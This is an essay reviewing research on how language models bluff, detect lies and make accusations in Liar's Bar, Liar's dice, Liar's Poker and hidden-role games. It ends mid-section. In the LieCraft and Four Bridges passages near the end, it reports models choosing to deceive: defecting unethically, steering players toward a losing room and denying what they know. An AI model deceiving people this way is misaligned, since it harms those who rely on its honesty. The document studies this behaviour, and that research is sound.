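Liar's Bar is a 2024 video game with a dice version and a card version. In the card version, each player gets five cards, and the game picks kings, queens or aces as the target rank. Players take turns putting one to three cards face down, and every play is a claim that all of those cards match the target. Jokers always match.

The next player may challenge. If any of the cards doesn't match the target, the player who put them down loses the challenge. Otherwise, the challenger loses. The loser fires at themselves with a six-chamber revolver that holds one bullet. The chance of elimination is one in six on a player's first shot, one in five on the second, and so on until the sixth, which always kills. After a challenge, the survivors get new hands and a new target, and the last player alive wins.

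In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) built a text version of Liar's Bar for four language models. They mainly wanted to study collusion, but also ran ordinary games for comparison. Their deck has 28 cards: eight kings, eight queens, eight aces and four jokers.

### No claim is provably false

In Cheat, a player with three kings knows that a claim of two kings is a lie, but nobody can have that kind of proof in Liar's Bar. The video game's deck has 20 cards, of which eight match the target. Even if a player holds five of those, three are left, and three is the most anyone can claim at once. In Zeng and Rudzicz's deck, 12 cards match, so at least seven are always outside the player's hand. A challenge reveals cards, but the round then ends and everyone gets a new hand, so the revealed cards prove nothing about later claims.

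As in Cheat, several claims in Liar's Bar can contradict one another without showing which one is the lie. A player who challenged only provable lies would therefore never challenge anyone. When a model catches a lie, it has either judged from the odds and its opponent's behaviour or guessed correctly by luck.

### Fixed hands

Zeng and Rudzicz also fixed the hands so that every player starts each round with two target cards, one joker and two cards that don't match. With four players, this uses all 12 matching cards.

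Random dealing would leave 4% of hands with no matching cards, 22% with only one, and 9% with four or five. A player with no matching cards has to lie on the first turn, and a player with five can't lie, so a model could have a high lie rate just because it got bad cards. With fixed hands, nobody has to lie on the first turn and everyone has the same options, so if one model consistently lies more on its first turn than another, the difference comes from how they play.

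Hands diverge later in the round only because of the players' choices, though the bullet's position is still random. A player who puts down all three matching cards at once has to lie on the next turn, while one who plays them one at a time can stay honest for three turns. Nobody can get rid of all five cards without lying at least once.

Fixed hands also make it easy to calculate how often a player picking cards at random would lie. One wrong card makes the whole play a lie, so a random player with a full hand would lie 40% of the time when playing one card, 70% when playing two and 90% when playing three.

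The drawback is that the rules in the models' prompt don't mention the fixed hands. Suppose a model has its usual three matching cards and an opponent opens by claiming three. From the rules in the prompt, the model could correctly calculate that the opponent had only a 28% chance of having three or more matching cards, but the opponent always has three. A model that counts cards well would be too suspicious of such claims, unless it worked out from earlier rounds that the hands never vary.

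Every listener in this version starts the round with the same number of matching cards, so researchers also can't check whether a model takes its own cards into account, as they could in Cheat.

### When a challenge pays

The prompt lists these points.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Challenging a lie | +2 |
| Letting an honest play pass | +2 |
| Challenging an honest play and surviving the shot | −1 |
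| Dying | −2 |
| Surviving a round in which another player dies | +1 |
| Getting rid of all five cards without a challenge | +2 |
| Being the last player alive | +3 |
| Being the second-last player alive | +2 |

Letting a lie pass isn't on the list of rewards and penalties, so it earns nothing. People playing with real cards couldn't use this system, because nobody would know whether an unchallenged play was honest.

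Let p be the chance that a claim is a lie. Leaving elimination aside, the average points from each decision are

challenge: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

let pass: 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

The two are equal when p is 60%. A player who thinks a claim is 55% likely to be a lie should therefore let it pass, even though it is probably false.

The break-even point is this high mainly because of the 2 points for letting an honest play pass. Without them, letting a claim pass would always earn zero, and challenging would score higher on average whenever p was above 33%.

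Huynh's rule for when to challenge gives the break-even point for any scoring system. If L is what a player loses by challenging a true claim instead of letting it pass, and G is what the player gains by challenging a lie instead of letting it pass, then

break-even chance = L ÷ (L + G)

Under Zeng and Rudzicz's points, L is 3, because the challenger loses 1 point and misses out on 2, and G is 2.

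The risk of elimination raises the break-even point. Suppose a player expects to earn 5 more points if it stays alive, and let r be the chance that its revolver fires. If it dies, it loses those 5 points and scores −2 instead of −1, so L becomes 3 + 6r. If the opponent's revolver has a one-in-six chance of firing, G rises to about 2.17, because the challenger may get a point for outliving the opponent. The break-even point is then 65% when the player faces its first shot, 73% when it faces its fifth and 81% when it faces its sixth.

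In the original video game, only survival matters. Four equally good players each have a one-in-four chance of winning. A player who dies loses that chance, while the death of a rival raises it to one in three, a gain of one twelfth. If the accuser's and the rival's revolvers are equally likely to fire, an accusation needs a 75% chance of being right to break even, the same as in the earlier example of four-player Cheat.

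The same suspicions can therefore produce very different catch rates. Suppose a player hears 100 claims and correctly judges that 20 have a 10% chance of being lies, 20 have a 30% chance, and so on for 50%, 70% and 90%. On average, 50 of the claims are lies. The table shows how the player would do under three scoring systems if it followed the break-even rule.

| Scoring | Break-even chance | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
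|---|---|---|---|---|
| No points for letting an honest play pass | 33% | 84% | 36% | 70% |
| The points above, leaving elimination aside | 60% | 64% | 16% | 80% |
| Survival only | 75% | 36% | 4% | 90% |

The player is equally good at judging claims in all three rows. Researchers who compare two models' catch rates from games with different rewards could easily mistake a difference in the rules for a difference in skill.

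These calculations leave out one advantage of challenging, which is that it ends the round before the challenger has to make a claim of its own. A player with no matching cards left would have to risk a bluff if it let the claim pass, so it may do better to challenge even when its suspicion is somewhat below the break-even point.

### How small models played

For their ordinary games, Zeng and Rudzicz used four small open-weight models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models played three series of 50 games. The researchers grouped the models into two pairs, and the table shows the averages for each pair.

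| Models | Lie rate | Share of claims challenged | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B | 47% | 96% | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 57% | 3.9 |

A player who picked cards at random from a full hand would lie 40% of the time when playing one card and 70% when playing two. Both models' lie rates fall between these figures, so they are weak evidence that the models chose when to lie.

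Mistral and Llama 3 challenged nearly every claim. If 54% of the claims they heard were lies, which is about halfway between the two lie rates, they must have caught at least 93% of the lies because they let so few claims pass. They must also have challenged at least 91% of the true claims, and their precision must have been between 52% and 56%, close to the base rate. Their high catch rate therefore doesn't show that they could detect lies.

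The prompt may have encouraged these models to challenge. Its one example answer shows a player challenging because it believes its opponent is bluffing, and small models may copy such examples. Researchers could test this by replacing the example with one in which the player lets the claim pass.

Llama 3.1 and Qwen were more selective, but not necessarily better at detecting lies. A player could challenge 57% of claims by guessing at random or by spotting almost every lie. Researchers would need to count how many of the challenged claims were false to tell which.

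If 54% of claims are lies, a player who can't tell which ones would earn more by never challenging. Leaving elimination aside, it would average 0.92 points per claim, compared with 0.62 if it challenged every claim. Mistral and Llama 3 earned more than twice as many points per game as the other pair, but this doesn't show that they were right to challenge so often. They also lied less often, which probably helped them lose fewer challenges, and their frequent challenges meant they often avoided having to make a claim.

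The models seem to have learned little about one another. After each round, the program asked them to update their written impressions of the other players, but neither pair's lie rate or challenge rate moved by more than two percentage points between the first 19 games and the last 31. A model whose claims went to Mistral or Llama 3 could have noticed that it was almost always challenged and started opening honestly each time, since every new hand had three matching cards. The averages give no sign that any model did this, though opposite changes within a pair could cancel out.

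*Social Behaviour and Strategic Adaptation of LLMs in Multiplayer Sequential Games*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, also tested open-source models in a text version of Liar's Bar. The models had distinct styles of play without special prompting. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B changed their strategies when they could see the complete game history and talk to the other players. These changes came mainly from the talking and significantly affected the scores.

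The history's smaller effect is somewhat surprising, since a player needs a record of past challenges to estimate how readily an opponent lies. These models may be swayed more by what opponents say than by how they have played. But a player's score depends on both its lies and its challenges, so a change in scores doesn't show whether talking made the models better or worse at detecting lies.

### Suspecting a lie without challenging it

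When a model doesn't challenge a lie, it may not have suspected anything. It may also have put the chance of a lie at 50%, in which case it was right not to challenge under Zeng and Rudzicz's scoring. Or it may have put the chance at 90% and failed to act on that belief. The log looks the same in all three cases, so researchers also need to find out what the model believed.

Zeng and Rudzicz's program requires a reason with every decision, but these reasons are a poor guide to the model's beliefs. The prompt tells the model not to include its thinking, and the response format puts the decision before the reason. Language models write their answers in order, so the model has already decided when it writes its reason, and it may be making up the explanation.

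*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* looked for beliefs in models' internal activity rather than relying only on what they write. It used three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Besides the 20-card poker game mentioned earlier, the models played a series of simple two-choice games and The Chameleon, in which one player tries to hide that they don't know the secret word.

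The researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it chose a move. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from that activity. They also asked the model about the same facts directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tests. The exception was guessing the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers couldn't use an ordinary probe and used another method instead.

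A probe could in principle work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. To check, the researchers trained the same kind of program directly on the information in the prompt. It performed nearly as well as the probe only at predicting an opponent's fixed strategy, which mostly requires counting past moves. On two harder questions about the two-choice games, it did little better than chance. The models therefore seem to have worked out much of the answers themselves.

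But the models made poor use of their beliefs. If they had played the best moves for the beliefs that the probes found, they would have earned more in about 95% of games. Part of the problem was a bias towards actions labelled with particular letters, regardless of the payoffs. When the researchers wrote the beliefs into the prompt, the models followed them more closely but still didn't consistently earn more.

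In Liar's Bar, a model could similarly have information that points to a lie but neither mention it nor challenge. Its catch rate would then understate how well it could detect lies. This interpretation needs care because the researchers trained the probes on the correct answers. A probe extracts the most accurate information it can from the model, whether or not the model uses it.

A model can also act on a belief that is badly wrong. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested this in a chess variant where a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. From the fourth turn, each player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which opposing piece was royal. The opponent was deterministic.

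Over 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it considered at least 50% likely to be royal. Only one was. If its probabilities had been accurate, about 31 or more would have been royal. Joshi also scored the probabilities for all captured pieces by their average squared error (lower is better). Gemini scored 0.14, while a forecaster who considered all the opponent's remaining pieces equally likely to be royal would have scored 0.02. A model with such poor beliefs can still win, so win rates might not reveal this problem.

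Unlike an accusation, a capture gains the player a piece even if that piece turns out not to be royal. Pieces that are easy to capture are also less likely to be royal, but a good forecaster would have allowed for that by giving those pieces lower probabilities.

The result may be unusually bad because of the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gave the least accurate confidence ratings in a benchmark of 15 models cited by Joshi. Four other set-ups, using GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed the same pattern more weakly, but each had only 8 to 24 such captures.

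Joshi distinguishes calibration, or whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right, from consistency, or whether its moves fit its stated beliefs. A Liar's Bar player could be perfectly consistent, challenging whenever it put the chance of a lie above 60%, and still lose points because its probabilities were wrong. If only 40% of the claims it rated at 70% were lies, challenging one of them would earn 0.2 points on average, compared with 1.2 for letting it pass. Another player could give accurate probabilities but lose points by ignoring them when it moved, which better calibration wouldn't fix.

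To measure both a model's belief and its move, researchers have to decide when to ask for the belief. Joshi's models gave their probabilities and their move in the same reply, while Kingston and colleagues used separate queries. A single reply ensures that the model has the same information for both, but writing down its probabilities may change the move it chooses. In two of Joshi's set-ups, models did 28 and 41 percentage points better on isolated positions than in full games. If researchers showed a model recorded claims from Liar's Bar one at a time, they could similarly overestimate how well it would judge them during a game.

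## Liar's dice and Liar's Poker: bids about what nobody can see

In Liar's dice and Liar's Poker, players make claims about everybody's dice or digits but can see only their own, so a false claim is often just a wrong estimate. Players of Cheat and Liar's Bar normally know whether they are lying, because their claims are about cards they have just put down.

### The rules

In Liar's dice, each player rolls dice, usually five, under a cup and looks at them in secret. The first player makes a bid such as "four threes", meaning that at least four of the dice on the table show a three. In many versions, ones are wild and count as whatever number is bid. The next player must either bid higher or challenge. After a challenge, everyone reveals their dice. If the bid was true, the challenger loses a die, and if it was false, the bidder does. The last player with any dice wins.

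Liar's Poker uses the eight digits of a banknote's serial number instead of dice. Wall Street traders played it for high stakes in the 1980s. A round ends only when all the other players challenge the same bid. The bidder may respond with one higher bid, called a rebid. The final bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is true and pays one to each if it is false.

In both games, a player who doesn't challenge has to bid higher, whereas a player in Cheat can let a claim pass. It can therefore make sense to challenge a bid that is probably true if every higher bid looks like an even worse choice.

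### What a player can work out

Suppose two players have two ordinary dice each and ones are wild. A player with a one and a three has two dice that count as threes. A bid of three threes is true if at least one of the opponent's dice is a one or a three. Each die has a one-in-three chance of that, so the chance that the bid is true is 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. A bid of four threes is true only if both of the opponent's dice count, which has a chance of 1/9, or 11%. Five threes is impossible with four dice.

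| Own dice that count as threes | Two threes | Three threes | Four threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 56% | 11% |
| One | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| None | 11% | 0% | 0% |

These chances apply to both the bidder and the listener, before either considers what the other's bids reveal. A bid is a lie if the bidder's own dice give it a 0% chance of being true, because the bidder can see that it is false. If only the listener's dice rule the bid out, the listener knows it is false, but it may not be a lie. For example, a player with neither a one nor a three knows that a bid of three threes is false, because the opponent has only two dice. The opponent may still have made the bid in good faith with a one and a three, when it had a 56% chance of being true.

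A successful challenge therefore shows only that the bid was false. Researchers can calculate catch rates and accusation precision for these games, but these measure how well a player detects false bids, few of which may be lies.

### Three definitions of a bluff

Researchers could define a bluff as a bid that is false, a bid that claims more than the bidder's own dice show, or a bid that the bidder thinks is unlikely to be true. The table shows how these definitions differ for a player who holds a one and a three. Its last column counts a bid as unlikely if its chance of being true is below 50%.

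| Bid | Opponent's dice | False | More than the bidder holds | Unlikely to the bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threes | Two fives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three threes | A three and a five | No | Yes | No |
| Four threes | A one and a three | No | Yes | Yes |

The first definition is the easiest to apply because the game program can check the dice, but it partly measures luck. The player makes the same decision in the first two rows, and only the opponent's dice determine whether it counts as a bluff.

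The second definition covers the most bids. A bid that the player's own dice fully support can't be false or unlikely, so every bluff under the other two definitions is also a bluff under this one. When there are many dice, the second definition covers far too many bids. With five players and five dice each, a player who has a single three and bids six threes is claiming five more than it holds. But the other 20 dice are hidden and each has a one-in-three chance of counting, so the bid is about 85% likely to be true.

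The third definition comes closest to what people usually mean by bluffing, but it depends on the bidder's beliefs. Researchers can calculate the chance that the bid is true from the bidder's dice, or ask the model to estimate it. Earlier bids complicate the calculation, since an opponent who has already bid threes is more likely to have some. Researchers also have to pick a cutoff. In poker, Singla and colleagues counted bets with less than a 35% chance of winning as bluffs.

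None of the three definitions of a bluff is the same as a lie, which requires the bidder to know that the bid is false. For example, a bid of four threes from a player with a one and a three is a bluff under the third definition, but the player can't rule the bid out. To compare these games with Cheat, researchers would need a separate count of bids that the bidder's own dice rule out.

### Language models against Solly

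Older benchmarks are of little use for studying bluffing in these games. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) included Liar's Dice among its ten games, but scored models on their results, not on how they bluffed or challenged.

*Beyond Reasoning* gives more detail about how models play. It describes Solly, a program trained on a small version of Liar's Poker in which each player gets three digits, each a 1, 2 or 3, and nothing is wild. Solly played billions of hands and learned a probability for each move, so it can make different bids with the same hand. In tests, Solly played against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, former Wall Street players, and a program trained only to beat it.

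The table shows the two-player results. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of hands that each side won by bidding and by challenging. Every hand ends with one player challenging the other's final bid, so these shares give each side's precision.

| Solly's opponent | Hands | Hands Solly won | Opponent's final challenges that were right | Solly's final challenges that were right |
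|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | 35% | 43% |
| o3 | 1,000 | 55% | 35% | 41% |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | 50% | 47% |
| Program trained to beat Solly | 1,000 | 44% | 63% | 49% |

Both models lost to Solly by more than chance would explain, but 100 hands are too few to show whether Solly or the human players were better. The models' challenges were usually wrong, though some may still have been the best move available. For example, if a model had a 35% chance of winning by challenging and only a 20% chance with its best higher bid, it was right to challenge.

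GPT-4.1 made the final challenge in about 76% of hands and o3 in about 60%, even though the models generally treated other players' bids as honest. They probably challenged more because bidding again looked too risky than because the last bid looked like a bluff. The researchers also thought the models played conservatively, perhaps bidding only when they had a better than even chance. GPT-4.1 never used the rebid, which would have let it escape some losing bids.

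### How the models' bids gave away their hands

GPT-4.1 and o3 chose their bids deterministically from the probabilities they calculated. GPT-4.1's calculations were vague, while o3 also used expected values, which may be why it did better.

An opponent who knows a deterministic bidder's pattern can exploit it. Suppose a model bids its own count plus one, the expected number of matches among the opponent's three digits. If it has exactly two 2s, it opens with "three 2s". An opponent who also has two 2s would normally put the chance of at least four 2s at 26%. From the bid, the opponent can infer that there are exactly four, so it can safely bid four and challenge any bid of five.

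The researchers saw a similar effect when Solly played a three-player game against two copies of o3. One copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, while Solly lost 3 and the other copy lost 12. The winning copy played just before Solly. The researchers think it benefited because the other copy's bids closely matched the cards it held. The two copies hadn't agreed to cooperate, but each treated bids as honest, which was correct for the other copy's bids.

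Human players would probably have noticed the pattern and used it. The models didn't adapt this way, although the researchers told them the true count and the winner after each hand. In the reasoning the researchers examined, the models neither tracked past hands to find weaknesses nor considered how a bluff now might affect later hands.

### Playing with Solly's advice

In a further experiment, the researchers gave models Solly's probabilities for each move before every decision. They tested o3 and newer models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly over 200 hands per condition. Every model lost to Solly overall without the advice, but most did better with it and some came out ahead.

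The researchers take the wins as evidence that the models' own reasoning helped, since a player who copied Solly should break even. But over only 200 hands, a player exactly as good as Solly would often finish 7 units per 100 hands ahead or behind by luck, so a small profit wouldn't show that a model had improved on the advice.

The advice usually reduced computation as well. GPT-5.4 used 932 reasoning tokens per decision with the advice and 4,049 without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, using slightly more with the advice (144 tokens) than without it (127).

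A model that does better with advice hasn't necessarily learned to bluff or detect bluffs. Solly's probabilities already include how often to bluff with a given hand and when to challenge, so the model could improve by following them without understanding why they work.

### SAGE and its prompted personalities

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, also gave a language model advice in Liar's dice, but their advice included information about its opponent. Each player had two dice with only three faces, and ones were wild. High bids are much safer than with ordinary dice because each hidden die has a two-in-three chance of counting as a three. If a player holds a one and a three, a bid of three threes is true 89% of the time and a bid of four threes 44%.

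SAGE adds three kinds of advice to the prompt. The first is a set of probabilities for each move from a near-equilibrium program. Even a perfect opponent could gain less than 0.01 points per game against this program, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1. The second is an estimate of the opponent's style, based on how it has bid and challenged in earlier games. The third is a set of hypotheses drawn from similar past positions, such as that a low opening bid may have been bait.

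The researchers tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, against six opponents. Two were programs, one that played at random and one that played near equilibrium. The other four were language models prompted to play different personalities: an honest player, a bluffer, an aggressive challenger and a conservative challenger.

| Player | Games won against the six opponents |
|---|---|
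| DeepSeek alone | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek with the opponent estimate | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek with the near-equilibrium advice | 69.8% |
| Near-equilibrium program alone | 68.3% |
| SAGE (all three kinds of advice) | 74.7% |

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the near-equilibrium advice. Removing that advice from SAGE lowered its score by 0.22 points per game, while removing the opponent estimate lowered it by only 0.06. The opponent estimate gave no improvement on its own. Each row covers 360 games, so SAGE's lead over DeepSeek alone is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over the near-equilibrium program is less certain, at about two standard errors. Two other ways of prompting a model won 73.6%, too close to SAGE's result to tell which is better.

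SAGE also played 60 games against each of ten other players. It finished ahead of five, level with three and behind two. One of the two that beat it was the near-equilibrium program. SAGE won 43% of those games, which is close enough to half that the difference could be due to chance.

SAGE's estimates of its opponents were often wrong. It consistently mistook the conservative challenger for the random player, and its estimate for the aggressive one kept changing. In one published example, it gave an 81% chance that the near-equilibrium program was the bluffer, which is an understandable mistake because good players bluff too.

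It isn't clear how much of this was SAGE's fault, because a personality prompt doesn't fix how a player behaves. The bluffer's prompt describes it as "bold, slippery, and confident", but doesn't specify how often it should bluff or with which dice. The conservative challenger is told to be slow to accuse, but not how unlikely a bid must be before it challenges. The model has to turn these descriptions into moves, and it may do so differently from one game to the next or after a software update. Its play may really have looked random, in which case SAGE judged it correctly.

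Researchers have to measure a prompted personality's bluffing rate again whenever they change the model. A scripted opponent with a fixed bluffing rate avoids this problem.

The honest player is prompted to make the highest truthful bid its own dice support, and to challenge if it can't truthfully raise. This rule is precise enough to turn into a program, but it leads to very poor challenges. Suppose the honest player has a two and a three and hears a bid of two threes. It can't raise truthfully, so it must challenge. The bid is true if either of the opponent's dice is a one or a three, which happens 89% of the time. This player has a lie rate of zero but would often lose dice by challenging true bids.

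### Why the best players bluff and make wrong accusations

The Liar's Poker player described earlier opens with "three 2s" only when it has exactly two of them, so an opponent who hears that bid can be certain that the player has two 2s. If the player also made the bid with half of the hands that contain a single 2, the opponent could be only 50% sure. The extra bids would be true only 26% of the time, but they would make the player's stronger hands harder to identify.

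Players also need to vary when they challenge. If a player never challenged a certain bid, opponents could make that bid with any hand, and if the player always challenged it, they would make it only when it was true. Game theorists look for a balance called a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, calculated such a balance for a simpler game. Two players each draw a secret number from 1 to 6 and claim to have that number or a higher one. Each sets a threshold and challenges if the other's claim reaches it. The higher claim earns 3 points, and each player gets 1 for a tie. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who challenges a true claim loses 2 points and the opponent gains 2. Players know their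 own numbers, so every bluff in this game is a lie.

In the equilibrium, a player with a 1 claims a 5 or a 6 at random, a player with a 2 claims a 3 or a 4 at random, and everyone else tells the truth. The four possible claims are equally common, and a third of each are lies. The player also chooses its threshold at random. It picks 4, 5 or 6 with probability 3/16 each, and otherwise picks 7, which means it never challenges.

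A challenge to any of these claims breaks even on average, because a one-third chance of gaining 4 points balances a two-thirds chance of losing 2. If more than a third of the claims were lies, opponents would profit by always challenging. With fewer lies, they would do better never to challenge, which would make lying more profitable.

A player who follows this strategy against a copy of itself lies in a third of its claims and is right in only a third of its challenges. It challenges 28% of lies and 28% of true claims, so its J score (catch rate minus false-alarm rate) is zero, the same as a random challenger's. Yet no other strategy would earn more against that opponent. A player who never lied would earn about 0.08 points less per round, because it would get nothing from its 1s and 2s. A player who never challenged would earn as much as one who followed the strategy, until its opponent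 noticed and bluffed more.

The best player is therefore not necessarily the one with the lowest lie rate or the highest accusation precision. In Liar's dice, an equilibrium player would probably have a J above zero, because its own dice help it recognise false bids. It would still sometimes bluff and challenge true bids.

Similar calculations apply to poker. According to *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, a player who can bet 1 unit into a pot of K, and who seems to have the better hand with probability P, should bluff with probability

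P ÷ ((1 + K)(1 − P))

and the opponent should call with probability K ÷ (1 + K). If the bet equals the pot and P is 25%, the player bluffs with one in six of its weak hands. In 200 hands, it would have 50 strong hands to bet and 25 bluffs. The opponent should call half of these bets, even though two thirds of its calls would lose.

Good bluffing doesn't always require random choices. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, discusses a classic poker model in which the player always bluffs with the weakest hands. The opponent still can't tell which bets are bluffs because it can't see the cards. But Norman shows that this solution fails if the player can choose among many bet sizes, and finds another in which the player bluffs at random with weak hands.

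### Equilibrium play as a yardstick

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had seven language models play their game. In the equilibrium, players with a 1, 2 or 3 bluff two thirds of the time. The models' rates ranged from 11% to 73%. A model could match the equilibrium rate and still play badly, for example by bluffing with a 3 and telling the truth with a 1.

GPT-4o mini's rate also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In games against itself, it bluffed 8% of the time with such numbers under the original instructions, and about two thirds of the time when Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same rules in more formal or minimal language. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed close to 59% with every wording.

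The program also recorded some decisions that the models never made. It limited the length of each reply, and Kimi K2 often used up the limit on reasoning before answering. In 1,274 of its 1,280 turns in this game, the reply was empty and the program entered a claim of 1, which can never be a bluff. Kimi therefore looked almost perfectly honest. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later found the error and withdrew the results for Kimi. They also corrected the 34% target in their first version, which came from a game with different payoffs.

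In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how far models were from equilibrium in Liar's dice. They used a version like SAGE's, with two three-faced dice per player, and asked models to state their probability of making each legal move. Across eight set-ups, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, these probabilities differed from near-equilibrium play by an average of 17 percentage points per move. A short written rule that compared the hand with a similar one reduced the average difference to 10.5 points. Stated probabilities may not match how often a model would actually make each move.

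Researchers use these small versions partly because the number of possible situations grows very quickly. Even with one six-sided die each, two players can face 24,576 situations, according to *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). The full two-player game of Dudo, a South American form of Liar's dice, has over 290 quintillion. Neller and Hnath grouped these into fewer than 22 million to compute the first near-optimal strategy for the full game (*Approximating Optimal Dudo Play with Fixed-Strategy Iteration Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, 2012).

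Equilibrium is a less useful benchmark with three or more players, because a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose if the others don't. It also doesn't show how to take full advantage of weak opponents. Against the honest player in SAGE, for example, the best strategy would be to treat every bid as true. That strategy would be far from equilibrium, and a bluffer could easily exploit it.

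## LieCraft and Werewolf: accusations when lies are told in conversation

In hidden-role games, a few players secretly work against the rest, and everyone talks before voting on whom to accuse. In Werewolf, the werewolves know one another and kill a player each night. By day, the survivors discuss who the werewolves are and vote to remove a suspect. Players in these games often make remarks such as "I don't trust Anna", which a game program can't check the way it checks a bid in Liar's dice, by counting the dice.

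The program still knows everyone's role, but a role doesn't show whether a statement is true. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a werewolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. The paper studied 150 Chinese-language games among 12 models. Five judge models, each shown single statements and a few labelled examples, could tell werewolves from villagers 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The judges may have detected differences in how werewolves talk rather than lies. By a dictionary-based count, werewolves used more emotional language than villagers, but almost all of the difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence".

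### Choosing to deceive

Werewolf assigns the deceptive roles, so a werewolf that deceives is playing the role it was given. In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), a game with five players and three missions, each player instead secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector at the start of each mission. Defectors learn everyone's role, while cooperators know only their own.

A mission has up to five rounds. In each round, the players pass around a shared hand of cards and each secretly plays one. Some cards help the mission and others harm it. The program shuffles the five cards before revealing them, so everyone sees how much harm the cards did but not who played them. The players then talk and vote on whether to stop early. When the mission ends, the cooperators can accuse one player by majority vote.

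Defectors earn a bonus if the cooperators fail to accuse one of them and the team either stopped early or let through at least three harmful cards per defector. A defector always has an excuse for a harmful card, because players sometimes have nothing better to play. Even five cooperators playing as well as possible have about a 9% chance of playing three harmful cards in a mission.

Olson and colleagues wrote ten versions of the game with the same rules and different stories. In the hospital version, defectors secretly favour some patients, and in the insurance version they deny claims for profit. Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 played over 1,000 games. The table shows how often five of the models chose to defect.

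| Model | All ten stories | Fantasy quest | Insurance | Parenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 29% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 | 22% | 88% | 5% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47% | 15% | 0% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 87% | 77% | 78% |

Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically, but the evidence for Claude is thin. Claude defected fairly often in only two of the ten scenarios, the fantasy quest and a story about criminals, and in no more than 2% of cases in any of the others. In the criminal story, cooperators get an illegal job done, while defectors seem to side with undercover police. Defecting there may be the more ethical choice, so it shouldn't count towards an average of unethical behaviour.

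Newer models also deceive without an assigned role. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) had four models choose among four rooms. Three held food, which was worth more to a player who didn't share it, and the fourth was a "death room" where a player lost a point. One player knew which room was which. In that position, GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every game.

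These figures use a broad definition of deception, which includes staying silent while another player plans to enter the death room. Grok mostly stayed silent, while the two Claude models usually suggested the death room to another player. Casey and colleagues classified only one of the 392 games as involving false statements about a room's safety or the player's own knowledge. When the researchers told every player that one of them knew the answer, the number rose to 42, and in 39 of those games the informed player denied being the one who knew. The models may have rarely lied outright in the original game because nobody asked them whether they knew the answer.

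Outright lies were rare in LieCraft too. Olson and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the defectors' successful deceptive speech into four types, and for 10 of the 12 models, none of it was direct falsehood. Most models relied on influencing the other players, and both Gemma models only shifted blame. The models in Milkowski's Among Us games were also evasive, especially under social pressure, but this rarely won them more games. A catch rate that counted only false statements, as in Cheat, would miss most of the deception in these games.

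### Accusing a player instead of a claim

A challenge in Cheat is about the cards just played. An accusation in LieCraft is about a person, and its difficulty depends on how many defectors there are. Olson and colleagues try to adjust for this. If a cooperator faces *d* defectors among the other four players, it scores

correct accusation: 4 ÷ d

wrong accusation: −(1 + d ÷ 4)

no accusation: 1 − d ÷ 2

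With one defector, a player who accuses at random is right a quarter of the time and averages about 0.06 points, so a score near zero means no skill. But the adjustment is incomplete, because a player who always accuses somebody and averages 1.4 points is right about 50% of the time with one defector and 83% with two. The 12 models averaged between about 1.1 and 1.7 points, and those scores are hard to convert to accuracy without knowing how many defectors each model faced.

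Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, but it was also the most frequent defector, and no model played against a copy of itself. The published rates imply that Gemini faced about 0.9 defectors per mission and Claude about 1.2. Coup has the same problem, since each model faced a different base rate of lies. Gemini was also a cooperator in only a fifth of its missions, so its score is based on fewer accusations.

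False suspicion can harm players even without a formal accusation. In Four Bridges, Casey and colleagues looked at 237 players who received an honest warning about the death room. Of those who questioned the warning, 44% went into the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. Doubt may not have caused the whole difference, but a model that distrusts everyone would ignore good advice along with bad.

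### When speakers label their own lies

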